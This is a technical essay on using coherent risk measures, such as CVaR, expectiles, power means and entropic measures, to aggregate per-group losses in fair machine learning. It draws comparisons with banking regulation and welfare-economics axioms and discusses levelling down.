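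For instance, a developer could use the larger group's loss as the score and ignore the smaller group. This score is coherent and, by the definition, law-invariant. The model above scores 0.1, although its mean loss is 0.42. No mixture of CVaRs can be lower than the mean, so this score is not such a mixture, and Kusuoka's theorem fails here. Pichler and Shapiro give a two-scenario counterexample, which they credit to Pflug and Römisch, and extend it to scores that average only over the scenarios with one particular probability.

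Having more groups doesn't necessarily make law invariance restrictive. With shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it requires the loss vectors (0.4, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.4, 0.4) to have the same score, because the two smaller groups together are as large as the first. But with shares of 0.48, 0.31 and 0.21, no two different sets of groups have the same total share, so law invariance again excludes nothing. Shares measured in a real population will usually be like this.

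*Kusuoka Representations of Coherent Risk Measures in General Probability Spaces* (2013) shows that a law-invariant measure has a Kusuoka representation, even in a space with atoms, if it can also be extended coherently to a family that includes all finite distributions.

For groups, we can get much the same result by treating a population of 1,000 people as 1,000 equal shares. Suppose the score covers every possible list of 1,000 personal losses and doesn't depend on who has which loss. The proof for equal groups then applies, and we can afterwards give each person the average loss of their group. These assumptions rule out a score that ignores the smaller group, because such a score would change if members of the two groups swapped losses. The assumptions seem reasonable, but they commit the developer to a rule for losses that differ within groups, even if the developer only wanted to compare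 group averages.

### Two equal groups leave one choice

With two groups of equal size, the whole theory comes down to one number. Let w be the largest weight that any weighting in Q puts on a single group. Law invariance lets us put this weight on whichever group is worse off, so

R(L) = w × higher loss + (1 − w) × lower loss = mean + c × gap,

where the gap is the difference between the two losses and c = w − ½. Since w is between ½ and 1, c is between 0, which gives the mean, and ½, which gives the maximum. If we require only convexity and R(0) = 0, c can grow with the gap, as it does for the entropic measure.

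A developer who uses a coherent score to compare two groups of equal size therefore doesn't need to debate which family to use. CVaR with β = ⅔, an expectile with r = 3, the mean plus the upper semideviation, and the two-person score all have c = ¼. They begin to differ when there are three groups. In the table, models X and Y each serve three groups of equal size.

| Score | Two groups: 0.10, 0.30 | X: 0.10, 0.10, 0.40 | Y: 0.10, 0.28, 0.28 |
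|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, β = ⅔ | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.280 |
| Expectile, r = 3 | 0.250 | 0.280 | 0.254 |
| Mean plus upper semideviation, c = 1 | 0.250 | 0.267 | 0.260 |
| Higher loss of two random people | 0.250 | 0.267 | 0.260 |

X is better under CVaR, and Y is better under the other three. CVaR weights the worst two groups equally, so X's low loss for its second group offsets its very high loss for the third. The last two rows have the same values here because each model has only two different group losses. They gave 0.235 and 0.247 for the groups with losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4.

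### How finance chose

The Basel Committee, which drafts banking standards for national regulators to adopt, first responded to the 2008 financial crisis by adding a "stressed" value at risk based on periods of market turmoil. In 2016 it replaced value at risk with CVaR, which it calls expected shortfall, for banks that use internal models. Adoption has been slow. Japan and Canada had introduced the new market-risk rules by 2024, but in 2025 the European Union postponed its version until January 2027, so some large banks' capital requirements still did not depend on expected shortfall in 2026.

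The committee moved from value at risk at 99% to expected shortfall at 97.5%. This changes little for normally distributed losses. Value at risk at 99% is the mean plus 2.33 standard deviations, and expected shortfall at 97.5% is the mean plus 2.34, by the formula Royset gives. For other losses, the new requirement can be higher or lower. A loan of 100 with a 1.5% chance of default has a 99% value at risk of 100 but a 97.5% expected shortfall of only 60. Kusuoka proved that a law-invariant coherent measure that never falls below value at risk must be at least as high as CVaR with the same tail fraction, so to guarantee at least the old requirement, the committee would have had to average over the worst 1% of losses.

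The change also set off a dispute over backtesting, which means checking a bank's forecasts against its later losses. For value at risk, a supervisor can count the days on which the loss exceeds the forecast. At the 99% level, there should be two or three such days in a year of 250 trading days. A measure is called elicitable if some penalty has its lowest expected value at the correct forecast, as squared error does for the mean. Supervisors can also use such a penalty to compare two banks' forecasts. Kou and Peng argued for quantiles partly because quantiles are elicitable and expected shortfall is not.

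An example in which expected shortfall is the average loss over the worst half of outcomes shows why it fails. A certain loss of 1 million has an expected shortfall of 1 million. So does a 25% chance of losing 2 million, because the worst half of outcomes is then split equally between losses of 2 million and zero. Suppose that some penalty made 1 million the best forecast in both cases. If a coin toss decided which position the bank held, each forecast's expected penalty would be the average of its expected penalties in the two cases, so 1 million would still be best. But the expected shortfall of the combined gamble is 1.25 million, so no penalty can make expected shortfall the best forecast in all three cases.

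Föllmer and Weber report that Tilmann Gneiting considered elicitability crucial for backtesting, while Acerbi and Balázs Székely, and separately Mark Davis, offered other views. If we require elicitability, then under mild conditions expectiles are the only law-invariant coherent measures left, and if we also want additivity for comonotonic losses, only the mean is left. Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel weakened the case for this requirement in 2016 by proving that value at risk and expected shortfall have a joint penalty, so a supervisor can compare forecasts of the pair.

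Checking a single bank doesn't require a penalty, and Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula suggests one way to do it. Suppose a bank forecasts a value at risk of z and an expected shortfall of r. By the formula, the true expected shortfall is at most z plus 1/β times the average loss in excess of z. So if r is too low, the average excess must be more than β(r − z), whether or not z is correct. With z = 10 million, r = 14 million and β = 2.5%, β(r − z) is 0.1 million a day, or 25 million over 250 days. A total excess far above 25 million is evidence that the bank has understated its risk. The evidence builds up slowly, because a few bad days account for most of the total. A poor forecast of z can also make a correct r look too low.

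## Why do the axioms carry over to group losses?

The financial reasons for the axioms don't automatically apply to groups of people, so a developer who wants to score models this way needs new reasons. Williamson and Menon gave one for each axiom. Their reason for monotonicity is at least as good as the bank's. Their main argument for convexity fails, but there are better ones.

### Equal losses and nearly equal losses

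Williamson and Menon call a model perfectly fair if every group has the same average loss. With the 0-or-1 loss, this means equal error rates. Demographic parity, another definition of fairness, requires a lender's model to approve the same fraction of applicants in every group, whether or not they would repay. Equalised odds, a third definition, requires approval rates to be equal across groups among applicants who would repay, and also among those who would not.

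Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of applicants in each of two groups. In one group, every error is refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid, and in the other, every error is lending to someone who defaults. The group losses are equal, so the model counts as perfectly fair, even though it treats the groups differently. A developer who thinks wrongful refusals are worse has to build this into the loss function, for instance by giving each one a loss of 2 instead of 1. Fröhlich and Williamson (2022) note that comparing group losses is only one of several ways to define fairness mathematically, and that it works only if the loss reflects what matters for fairness.

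A developer with a finite sample can't guarantee exactly equal group losses on new data, so Williamson and Menon also call a model ε-approximately fair if the deviation of its group losses, under a chosen deviation measure, is below ε. If the measure is the standard deviation and the smaller of two groups is a share p of the population, the deviation is √(p(1 − p)) times the gap between their losses. This is half the gap when the groups are equal in size, but the paper gives half the gap for any two groups. A limit of 0.05 allows a gap of almost 0.10 between equal groups, 0.17 if one group is a tenth of the population, and 0.50 if it is a hundredth.

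Neither definition depends on how high the losses are, so Williamson and Menon minimise the mean loss plus λ times the deviation. They ask which aggregators of this general kind are sensible.

### Seven axioms and a corollary

They call an aggregator a "fairness risk measure" if it has seven properties, F1 to F7: convexity, positive homogeneity, monotonicity, lower semicontinuity, translation invariance, aversity and law invariance. Lower semicontinuity means if a sequence of loss vectors approaches L and none of them scores above some level, L doesn't score above it either. Aversity means the score is higher than the mean whenever the group losses are not all equal.

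Every fairness risk measure is coherent, because Williamson and Menon define coherence by the first five properties. The representation theorem therefore applies, so each of these scores is the highest average loss over some set of population mixes. The mean shows that the converse is false, since it is coherent but not averse and so isn't a fairness risk measure.

Lower semicontinuity needs no separate justification when there are finitely many groups, because it follows from monotonicity and translation invariance, which together make the score continuous. Williamson and Menon include it to avoid problems with limits.

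### A mean plus a deviation

The link between these scores and measures of inequality comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev (2011), in *The Fundamental Risk Quadrangle in Risk Management, Optimization and Statistical Estimation*. Given a score R, define

D(L) = R(L) − mean of L, so that R(L) = mean of L + D(L).

R is the mean plus D, and the mean is linear, so R is convex exactly when D is. R gives a constant loss its own value exactly when D is zero for constants, and R is averse exactly when D is positive for every nonconstant loss. Apart from the technical condition on limits, these properties define "regular" risk and deviation measures, so the formula gives a one-to-one correspondence between the two.

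A developer who chooses an aggregator therefore also chooses a way to measure inequality, and these can disagree. Here are the three models with four equal groups again:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| CVaR at β = ½, minus the mean | 0.10 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Standard deviation | 0.17 | 0 | 0.12 |

C is slightly more unequal than A when measured by the deviation associated with CVaR, but much less unequal when measured by the standard deviation. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness* (2022) lists eight widely used deviation-based fairness measures and warns that they can lead to remarkably different conclusions.

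Williamson and Menon choose CVaR, but their equations 23 and 24 for computing it contain a slip. Their level α is 1 − β, so the score approaches the maximum as α approaches 1, as they correctly say. For n equal groups, the score should therefore average the losses of the worst n(1 − α) groups, but the equations average the worst nα. At α = 0.75, model A's score should be 0.50, the loss of its worst group, while the printed formula gives 0.23, the average of its worst three. The two calculations agree at α = ½. The slip appears in both the preprint and the published version. It should not have affected their experiments, because the formula they train on has the correct factor.

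### When does a deviation reward levelling down?

Suppose 90% of people belong to a group with a loss of 1 and 10% to a group with a loss of 0. The mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so a score that adds the two is 1.2. If the developer makes the predictions for the smaller group worse until its loss is also 1, the score improves to 1 even though nobody has benefited.

This is levelling down: narrowing a gap by making the better-off group worse off, with no gain to the other. If a is the larger group's loss and b is the smaller group's, the score is

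1.2a − 0.2b whenever a is at least b.

The weight on the smaller group is negative, so the developer can lower the score by increasing that group's loss. Grechuk and colleagues call monotonicity a "watershed requirement" because only a monotone score can be read as a worst case over alternative probabilities, which cannot be negative.

Williamson and Menon justify monotonicity on the grounds that the overall score shouldn't rise if every group's loss goes down. A bank has the same reason for wanting a monotone capital rule, and it carries over without difficulty. Monotonicity also rules out any reward for levelling down, since a monotone score can't fall when no group's loss falls. If anything, the axiom matters more for group losses, because a developer who minimises a score that isn't monotone has an incentive to harm people, whereas a bank whose capital rule isn't monotone may hold some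 idle cash.

How much deviation can we add to the mean before this happens? If R is monotone, L can't score more than a uniform loss equal to its maximum. So R(L) ≤ max L, which means

D(L) ≤ max L − mean of L.

In the example the right-hand side is 0.1, and the standard deviation is three times that.

The condition is also sufficient if R is convex. Assume that no loss vector scores more than its maximum, and let L ≤ M for every group. For any δ between 0 and 1,

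L = (1 − δ)M + δ[M + (L − M)/δ].

Since L − M is never positive, the losses in the square bracket are no higher than those in M, so their risk R is at most max M. Convexity then gives R(L) ≤ (1 − δ)R(M) + δ max M. The right-hand side approaches R(M) as δ shrinks to zero, so R(L) ≤ R(M).

The next table applies the condition to the same two groups. Levelling down would bring the score in every row to 1. The last column gives the largest multiple of each deviation that we can add to the mean without breaking monotonicity.

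| Deviation | Value | Mean + deviation | Largest safe multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest loss minus lowest | 1.00 | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.33 |
| CVaR at β = ½, minus the mean | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Upper semideviation | 0.09 | 0.99 | 1.11 |

Let p be the smallest group's share of the population. A developer can safely add up to p times the gap between the highest and lowest group losses to the average loss, or up to √(p/(1 − p)) times the standard deviation. If the smallest group makes up 1% of the population, these limits are 0.01 and about 0.10. Adding the whole gap means using a multiple of 1, which is far above the limit.

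The upper semideviation is safer because it counts only losses above the mean. *Risk-averse Fair Multi-class Classification* (2025) recommends it for this kind of aggregation for the same reason. CVaR is also safe, but only if its deviation is left unscaled. Williamson and Menon correctly note that multiplying a deviation by λ gives another deviation, but the new one may break the condition. With λ = 2, the CVaR row becomes 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, and levelling down again reduces the aggregate.

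The mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation is convex, although Remark 9 of the paper says it is not and excludes it from the fairness risk measures for that reason. The published version repeats the mistake. The score is convex because the standard deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations, and multiplying every loss by a positive constant multiplies the standard deviation by the same constant. Rockafellar and Uryasev state that the score is subadditive, and Rockafellar had already named monotonicity as the axiom that fails. But monotonicity can hold for the two-group score that the remark refers to, which is the mean plus λ/2 times the gap between the two losses. When the groups are the same size, this score satisfies all seven axioms for 0 < λ ≤ 1, and at λ = 1 it equals the higher of the two losses.

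### Splitting a model into parts

Williamson and Menon's main argument for convexity is close to the merger argument for subadditivity, which *Bigger is not Always Safer* disputes even for banks. They split a loss vector into parts, one for each group, where each part keeps that group's loss and sets all the others to zero. Without convexity, they argue, the scores of the parts could add up to less than the score of the whole, so splitting into groups would automatically lower the risk. (As printed, each part also carries a factor for the group's share, and the parts then don't add up to the whole. Dropping the factor repairs this.)

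For example, the 75% quantile of Model C's loss is 0.30. If we split the loss into four parts, each part is zero for three quarters of the population, so its 75% quantile is 0 and the four quantiles add up to 0.

But there is no reason to add these four numbers, because the developer releases only one model. The four parts describe imaginary models, each perfect for three groups, and their total has no bearing on the real model's score. When a bank splits, by contrast, two firms really exist, and the capital they hold between them is the sum of their requirements. Dividing a group into smaller groups is a different operation, because it replaces one entry of the loss vector with several.

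Adding scores makes sense when the loss itself has components. Suppose one team works on false alarms and another on missed cases, and each keeps the score of its own errors below 0.10. Subadditivity then guarantees that the score of the total error rates is below 0.20, which is useful but a weak justification for an axiom.

### Mixing two models

Convexity has a more natural interpretation for groups. Suppose model A has losses of 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.50 on four groups, and a mirror-image model has losses of 0.50, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10. If a coin toss decides which model is used for each person, the group losses are 0.30, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.30.

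| Score | Either model | The mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CVaR, β = ½ | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Maximum | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 75% quantile | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The mixture makes as many errors as either model, and no group does as badly as the worst-off group did before. If a score is convex, the mixture's score can't be worse than the average of the two models' scores. The quantile isn't convex, and its value triples when the models are mixed.

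Somebody could defend the quantile by arguing that a service becomes useless once it is wrong more than a quarter of the time, in which case the mixture leaves two groups without a usable service instead of one. A developer who adopts convexity gives up that kind of threshold and accepts that spreading errors over more groups is never worse than concentrating them. That seems right for most error rates, but it is a judgement about people that the mathematics of portfolios can't settle. The coin toss may also be objectionable in itself, since two patients with identical symptoms could get different advice, which a score computed from group averages can't reflect.

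The other good argument is that convexity makes training easier. Instead of tossing a coin, average the predictions of two models f and g, and call the result h. If the loss function is convex, as squared error is, each group's loss under h is at most the average of its losses under f and g. So

R(L(h)) ≤ R(½L(f) + ½L(g)) ≤ ½R(L(f)) + ½R(L(g)).

The first step uses monotonicity and the second uses convexity. The score is therefore a convex function of the predictions, so any local minimum an algorithm reaches is a global minimum. This should be the primary motivation for convexity, though Williamson and Menon call it a "side benefit" and treat the splitting argument as the primary motivation.

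A tiny example shows what happens without monotonicity. Suppose the larger group, with 90% of people, has a squared error of 1 whatever the developer does. For the smaller group the model predicts some number x, and the true value is 0, so its loss is x². For x between −1 and 1, the mean plus the standard deviation is

1.2 − 0.2x².

The score has a local maximum at the correct prediction, x = 0. It is lowest at x = −1 and x = 1, where the smaller group's loss has risen to 1. If we use the upper semideviation instead, the score is 0.99 + 0.01x², and its only minimum is at x = 0.

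This argument has limits. The 0-or-1 loss isn't convex, and a neural network's losses aren't convex functions of its weights, so no aggregator can make those problems convex. Ease of computation also gives the developer a reason to prefer a convex score, but it gives the people in the groups no such reason. A non-convex score might be worth the extra computation if it expressed the right moral view.

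### The zero and the unit of the loss

For a bank, translation invariance makes sense because a euro of capital covers a euro of loss. This reason doesn't apply to group losses, because accuracy can't be held in reserve as capital can. Williamson and Menon instead justify the axiom on the grounds that adding the same constant to every loss changes the average but not the unfairness.

Suppose a uniform loss of c scores c. Then R(L) is the uniform loss that is as bad as L. If moving the zero of the loss scale should not change how two loss vectors compare, then L + c must be as bad as a uniform loss of R(L) + c, so R(L + c) = R(L) + c. If changing the unit should not matter either, the same reasoning gives R(tL) = tR(L), which is positive homogeneity.

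Some losses do have an arbitrary zero. For example, a model might predict a probability density for the right dose of a drug, and its loss might be minus the natural logarithm of the density at the true dose. Switching from milligrams to grams multiplies every density by 1,000, which lowers everyone's loss by 6.9. That change of units should not affect which model is fairer.

An error rate of zero means no errors, so ratios between error rates are meaningful. If two groups have losses of 0.01 and 0.05, the second group's error rate is five times the first's, but if the losses are 0.41 and 0.45, it is only about 10% higher. Under translation invariance, both pairs have the same deviation. Someone who judges inequality by ratios will reject the axiom, and Williamson and Menon's argument gives them no reason to accept it, because the argument assumes that inequality depends on differences.

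Positive homogeneity is easier to justify, because it keeps the ranking of models the same whether error rates are fractions or percentages. The main reason to drop it for groups is that a high error rate may be more than proportionally bad, which is also the reasoning behind the entropic measure. Positive homogeneity is the only axiom that Williamson and Menon consider "desirable but not essential", because a score that quadrupled whenever the losses doubled would also rank models the same way under any unit. But such a score would violate translation invariance, which, together with R(0) = 0, makes the score of a uniform loss of 2 twice that of a uniform loss of 1.

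### Any inequality, for any group?

Artzner and colleagues did not require aversity, and a bank that measures risk by the mean satisfies all their axioms. Williamson and Menon need aversity because a score without it might not penalise departures from perfect fairness at all.

Aversity requires the score to exceed the mean whenever losses differ between groups, whichever group is better off. A developer who wants to protect one minority that earlier systems served badly might use the higher of the ordinary mean and a mean that gives this minority extra weight. This score is coherent, but it isn't averse, because it equals the ordinary mean when the minority is better off than everyone else.

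A gap between the groups' losses also counts regardless of its cause. Suppose an illness is harder to detect in one of two equally sized groups, so that no model can bring that group's loss below 0.30, while the other group's loss could be 0.05. If the first group's loss is 0.32, an averse coherent score favours lowering it by 0.01 even if this raises the second group's loss by slightly more than 0.01. Some people will consider this proper concern for the worse-served group, while others will object that it treats a fact of biology as unfairness. Williamson and Menon's definition of perfect fairness is consistent with the first view, since it requires equal losses and makes no allowance for difficulty.

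Law invariance means that swapping the losses of two groups of equal size leaves the score unchanged. In finance, the reason for this axiom is practical, since a reserve of 10 million pays for a loss of 10 million in any scenario. For groups, the reason is impartiality, and Williamson and Menon call the axiom clearly desirable because a group's identity shouldn't matter.

Law invariance alone does not guarantee impartiality between groups. When no two sets of groups have the same total share of the population, it excludes no way of aggregating their losses. Williamson and Menon also let a developer replace the population shares with other weights, to privilege some groups over others, and law invariance then holds relative to the new weights. If two groups of equal size have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, swapping their losses changes the score a great deal without violating the axiom. Impartiality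 therefore depends on how the developer chooses the weights.

### Critics of strict equality

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that much of fair machine learning routinely produces levelling down. Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients.

Suppose the groups are equal in size and the miss rates are 0.30 for Black patients and 0.10 for white patients. The developer flags more of the uncertain Black patients as high risk, which lowers their miss rate to 0.20 but leads to some unnecessary scans. Lowering it further would cause too many false alarms. The developer can still close the gap by flagging fewer white patients, until their miss rate is also 0.20. This second change leaves more cancers undetected and helps no Black patient.

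| Score | Miss rates 0.20 and 0.10 | Miss rates 0.20 and 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap alone | 0.10 | 0 |
| Mean + gap | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Mean + half the gap (the maximum) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Mean + a quarter of the gap | 0.175 | 0.20 |

This can happen without any developer intending it. Developers usually look for the most accurate model whose gap between groups is small enough. Mittelstadt and colleagues explain that changing the predictions a classifier is least sure of reduces accuracy the least, and both groups contain such cases. The most accurate way to make the groups equal is therefore to raise the worse-off group part of the way and lower the better-off group to meet it.

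Williamson and Menon's approximate fairness would have the same effect if a developer used it as a strict limit. In the example with x, the larger group's loss is fixed at 1, so requiring a gap of at most 0.2 forces the smaller group's loss up from 0 to 0.8. A tight limit on the deviation acts like a very large λ, so the bound on safe multiples no longer prevents such increases in loss.

Mittelstadt and colleagues also ran the standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits. They used census data with Fairlearn, enforcing three kinds of equality in turn, and German credit data with IBM's AI Fairness 360. Each time, the worse-off group improved and the better-off group got worse on the measure in question. This doesn't prove that the better-off group's decline was needless, since some of it may have been necessary for the improvement. They cite stronger evidence from Zietlow and colleagues,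 who found that most of the fairness methods they examined in computer vision narrowed the gap while lowering average recall, the fraction of true cases that a model finds, for every group.

The critics call the underlying habit "strict egalitarianism by default". Developers measure only the gap, so they can improve only the gap. The critics accept gaps as a warning sign that a system may be harming a group, but they object to using gaps to choose models. After considering possible justifications, they conclude that levelling down is rarely defensible in practice. Dentcheva and Tian, who do use coherent risk measures, likewise insist that decision makers should not violate individual rights to satisfy a group-level metric.

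Using a monotone score addresses only part of this criticism. Levelling down never improves the score, but it may leave the score unchanged, as it does for the maximum in the screening example. CVaR has the same weakness. When 90% of people have a loss of 1, CVaR with any tail fraction up to 0.9 is 1, whether the other 10% have a loss of 0 or 1. An algorithm that minimises CVaR could therefore return either model. Requiring aversity doesn't prevent this, because CVaR is averse for every tail fraction below 1.

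To break such ties, a measure must give every group some weight in every weighting that can be the worst. Expectiles meet this condition, as do the expected value of the higher loss between two random people and CVaR mixed with a little of the mean. For example, 0.9 × CVaR + 0.1 × mean rises from 0.99 to 1 after levelling down.

Even then, a large sacrifice for a tiny gain can improve the score. Under the maximum, changing two groups' losses from 0.10 and 0.50 to 0.49 and 0.49 is an improvement, although the first group's loss nearly quintuples and the second's falls by only 0.01. This isn't strictly levelling down, because one group gains, but the critics would probably be no happier with it. The weights determine how large a sacrifice a given gain can justify. If two groups are equal in size and the worse-off one has a weight of 0.75, reducing its loss by 0.01 justifies increasing the other's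 by at most 0.03.

Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace equality with minimum rates, such as a rule that the system must find at least 80% of future cancers in every group. This rule caps every group's miss rate at 0.20, so it limits the maximum loss, and the maximum is a coherent score. Both outcomes in the table satisfy the rule, but levelling down raises the mean, so a developer who minimises the mean under this cap would stop at miss rates of 0.20 and 0.10. The cap does not reward lowering the worse-off group's miss rate below 0.20, so much of the moral judgement that went into choosing the aggregator now goes into choosing that number.

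## Do the axioms of social welfare lead to the same aggregators?

Williamson and Menon started from the axioms of finance and looked for reasons to apply them to groups. Welfare economists have their own axioms for combining many people's well-being into one number, and Cousins (2021) applies these to group losses in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*. The paper seeks to minimize "malfare", an overall measure of harm that is the opposite of welfare. The two sets of axioms overlap heavily, but the welfare axioms lead to a different family of aggregators.

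### Cousins's axioms

Cousins (2023), in *Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare*, reduces the list to eight axioms, for group losses that are never negative:

- *Strict monotonicity.* If all losses are positive, raising any group's loss raises the score.
- *Weighted symmetry.* Relabelling the groups, along with their shares, changes nothing.
- *Weighted decomposability.* Splitting a group into two groups with the same loss changes nothing.
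- *Continuity.* Small changes in the losses never make the score jump.
- *Separability.* A group whose loss is the same under two models does not affect which model ranks better.
- *Positive homogeneity.* Doubling every loss doubles the score.
- *Unit scale.* If every group has a loss of 1, the score is 1.
- *Weak transfer principle.* Some shift of loss from the worst-off group to the best-off group, with the mean unchanged, does not make the score worse.

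Symmetry and decomposability together are stronger than law invariance for a fixed set of groups. If two groups differ in size, a score that depends only on the larger group's loss is law-invariant, but it violates decomposability because splitting the larger group in half can make the other group the largest.

The transfer principle goes back to the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton. Their version covers every mean-preserving shift of loss from a worse-off group to a better-off one that doesn't reverse the groups' order. Cousins proves that the weak version implies this stronger one if the other seven axioms hold.

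Separability, which Cousins calls "independence of unconcerned agents", is the only axiom with no counterpart in the theory of coherent measures.

Let sᵢ be the share of group i. Cousins's theorem is that the first seven axioms leave only the power means,

M(L) = (s₁L₁ᵖ + … + sₙLₙᵖ)^(1/p),

where p is now an exponent and can be any number (at p = 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean). The transfer principle then requires p ≥ 1. At p = 1 the score is the mean, and as p grows it approaches the maximum.

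| p | A | B | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.210 | A, C, B |
| 2 | 0.265 | 0.250 | 0.240 | C, B, A |
| 4 | 0.354 | 0.250 | 0.272 | B, C, A |
| Maximum | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.340 | B, C, A |

### Why only power means are left

Separability means that the rate at which we would trade one group's loss for another's doesn't depend on anybody else's loss. With three or more groups, this lets us measure how bad each group's loss is on its own and add up the results. This step is a theorem by Gérard Debreu, and its proof also uses continuity and monotonicity. Symmetry and decomposability ensure that all groups share one increasing function f and that the weights are the group shares, so models rank by

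s₁f(L₁) + … + sₙf(Lₙ).

Homogeneity and unit scale imply that a uniform loss of c has a score of c. The score is therefore f⁻¹ of this sum, a quasi-arithmetic mean. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) describes this mean as "just an arithmetic mean disguised by a change of variable".

To find f, suppose that it has a derivative f′, and take two groups of equal size with losses x and y. A small cut in the first group's loss is worth f′(x)/f′(y) times as much as the same cut in the second's. Multiplying all losses by t can't change how models rank, so this ratio has to stay the same:

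f′(tx)/f′(ty) = f′(x)/f′(y).

Among continuous functions, only powers of x have this property. If f′ is proportional to xᵖ⁻¹, then f is xᵖ up to a constant factor, or log x when p = 0. The transfer principle requires a cut to count at least as much when it goes to the worse-off group, so f′ can't decrease, which means p ≥ 1.

If we require translation invariance instead of homogeneity, the same argument applies, but the ratio must stay the same when we add c to both losses. So f′ must be exponential or constant, which makes the score the entropic measure or the mean, respectively. *Scales of quasi-arithmetic means determined by invariance property* (2014) gives short proofs of both results and remarks that the exponential one has been "proved and reproved many times".

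If we require both, f′ must be both a power function and an exponential function, so it is constant and only the arithmetic mean is left. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) states the same result for measurements, that the arithmetic mean is the only suitable quasi-arithmetic mean for quantities whose zero and unit are arbitrary, such as temperature in degrees Celsius.

### The two lists differ by one axiom

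Suppose two groups of equal size have losses of 0 and 1. The power mean with p = 2 is √0.5 ≈ 0.707. If we add 1 to both losses, it becomes √2.5 ≈ 1.581, but translation invariance requires 1.707.

Power means with p ≥ 1 are subadditive, as Cousins also shows, so on non-negative losses they have every property of a coherent measure except translation invariance. Each is still the largest weighted sum of the losses over a set of weights, but the weights can add up to less than 1. With p = 2 and two groups of equal size, the worst weights are 0 and 0.707 for losses of 0 and 1, and 0.316 and 0.632 for losses of 1 and 2. Adding the same loss to every group can therefore raise the score by less than that loss.

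Adding the same amount to every group's loss can change which model is better. At p = 2, model B scores 0.250 and model A scores 0.265. If every group's loss rises by 0.1, B scores 0.350 and A scores 0.346.

Coherent measures can violate separability. Suppose a developer compares two models by CVaR over the worst two of four equal groups. The group losses are (x, 0.50, 0.10, 0.10) for the first model and (x, 0.35, 0.30, 0.10) for the second, with the same x in both.

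| x | First model | Second model | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.325 | First |
| 0.6 | 0.550 | 0.475 | Second |

When the first group's loss, x, is 0, two of the other three groups make up the worst half. When x is 0.6, the first group is in the worst half, so only the highest of the other three losses counts. The choice between the models therefore depends on x, even though x is the same under both models.

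CVaR also violates strict monotonicity, because it can give the best-off groups no weight. But the expected value of the higher of two randomly chosen people's losses gives weight to everyone, and it satisfies all of Cousins's axioms except separability. The power mean with p = 2 has all of Williamson and Menon's seven properties except translation invariance.

The conflict arises only with three or more groups. With two groups, if one group's loss is the same under both models, a strictly monotone score always ranks the model with the lower loss for the other group as better. The mean plus a quarter of the gap therefore satisfies separability, homogeneity and translation invariance when there are two equal groups and no rule for splitting them.

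### Three families

Economists have studied all three ways of keeping two of these properties and giving up the third.

| Family | Keeps | What can reverse a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Power means (Atkinson) | Separability, scale | Adding the same loss to every group |
| Entropic measures (Kolm and Pollak) | Separability, translation | Multiplying every loss by the same number |
| Spectral measures, or generalised Gini functions (Weymark, Yaari) | Scale, translation | Changing the loss of a group that both models treat alike |

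The Atkinson index, designed for incomes, is the fraction of total income that a society would give up to have the rest shared equally. Sheriff and Maguire (2013), in *Ranking Distributions of Environmental Outcomes Across Population Groups*, found that analysts had been applying the same formula to pollution and health risks. If the formula treats a higher number as better, more pollution counts as an improvement. If we reverse the ranking to fix this, making exposure more equal counts as a change for the worse. Their corrected index changes the exponent from 1 − α to 1 + α, where α measures the aversion to inequality. This is the power mean with p = 1 + α, which Cousins later derived for machine learning.

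The correction also changes the meaning of the index, which becomes the percentage by which the average loss could rise without making society worse off, if everyone then bore the same loss. At p = 2 the index is 32% for model A, because its score of 0.265 is that much higher than its average loss.

The Kolm–Pollak form is another name for the entropic measure. *A scalable optimization approach for equitable facility location* (2024) applies it to the distances people travel to a facility. The score is the distance that would be as bad, if everyone had to travel it, as the actual distances are.

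The ordinary Gini coefficient belongs to the third family. The expected value of the higher loss among two randomly chosen people equals the mean loss times one plus the Gini coefficient. Model A has a mean loss of 0.20 and a Gini coefficient of 0.375, so its two-person score is 0.20 × 1.375 = 0.275, as before.

With three equal groups, the mean is the only separable spectral measure. Let w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ be the weights on the groups, ordered from worst off to best off. When one group is worst off, the other two have weights in the ratio w₂ : w₃. As that group's loss falls, the ratio becomes w₁ : w₃ when it is in the middle and w₁ : w₂ when it is best off. Separability requires these ratios to be the same, so all three weights must be equal, which makes the score the mean.

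The maximum, with weights of 1, 0 and 0, comes close. If the third group has a very high loss, the maximum ties any two models that share that loss, but it never reverses their order. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, reports that combining the Gini and power-mean axioms leaves only the mean and the maximum. The maximum qualifies only if we accept such ties and give up strict monotonicity, which is why the 2021 theorem restricts p to finite values. Any score strictly between the mean and the maximum must lack one of the three properties.

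### Scoring accuracy instead of error

A developer using power means cannot avoid the theory of malfare by converting each error rate into an accuracy and maximising an ordinary welfare function, because this generally gives different answers. At p = 2, a group with an error rate of 0.02 counts twice as much as an equally large group with an error rate of 0.01. Getting the same ratio from their accuracies of 0.98 and 0.99 requires a welfare exponent of about −67. With that exponent, a group with an accuracy of 0.50 would count about a trillion times as much as an equally large group with an accuracy of 0.75, whereas at p = 2 their error rates of 0.50 and 0.25 give a ratio of 2.

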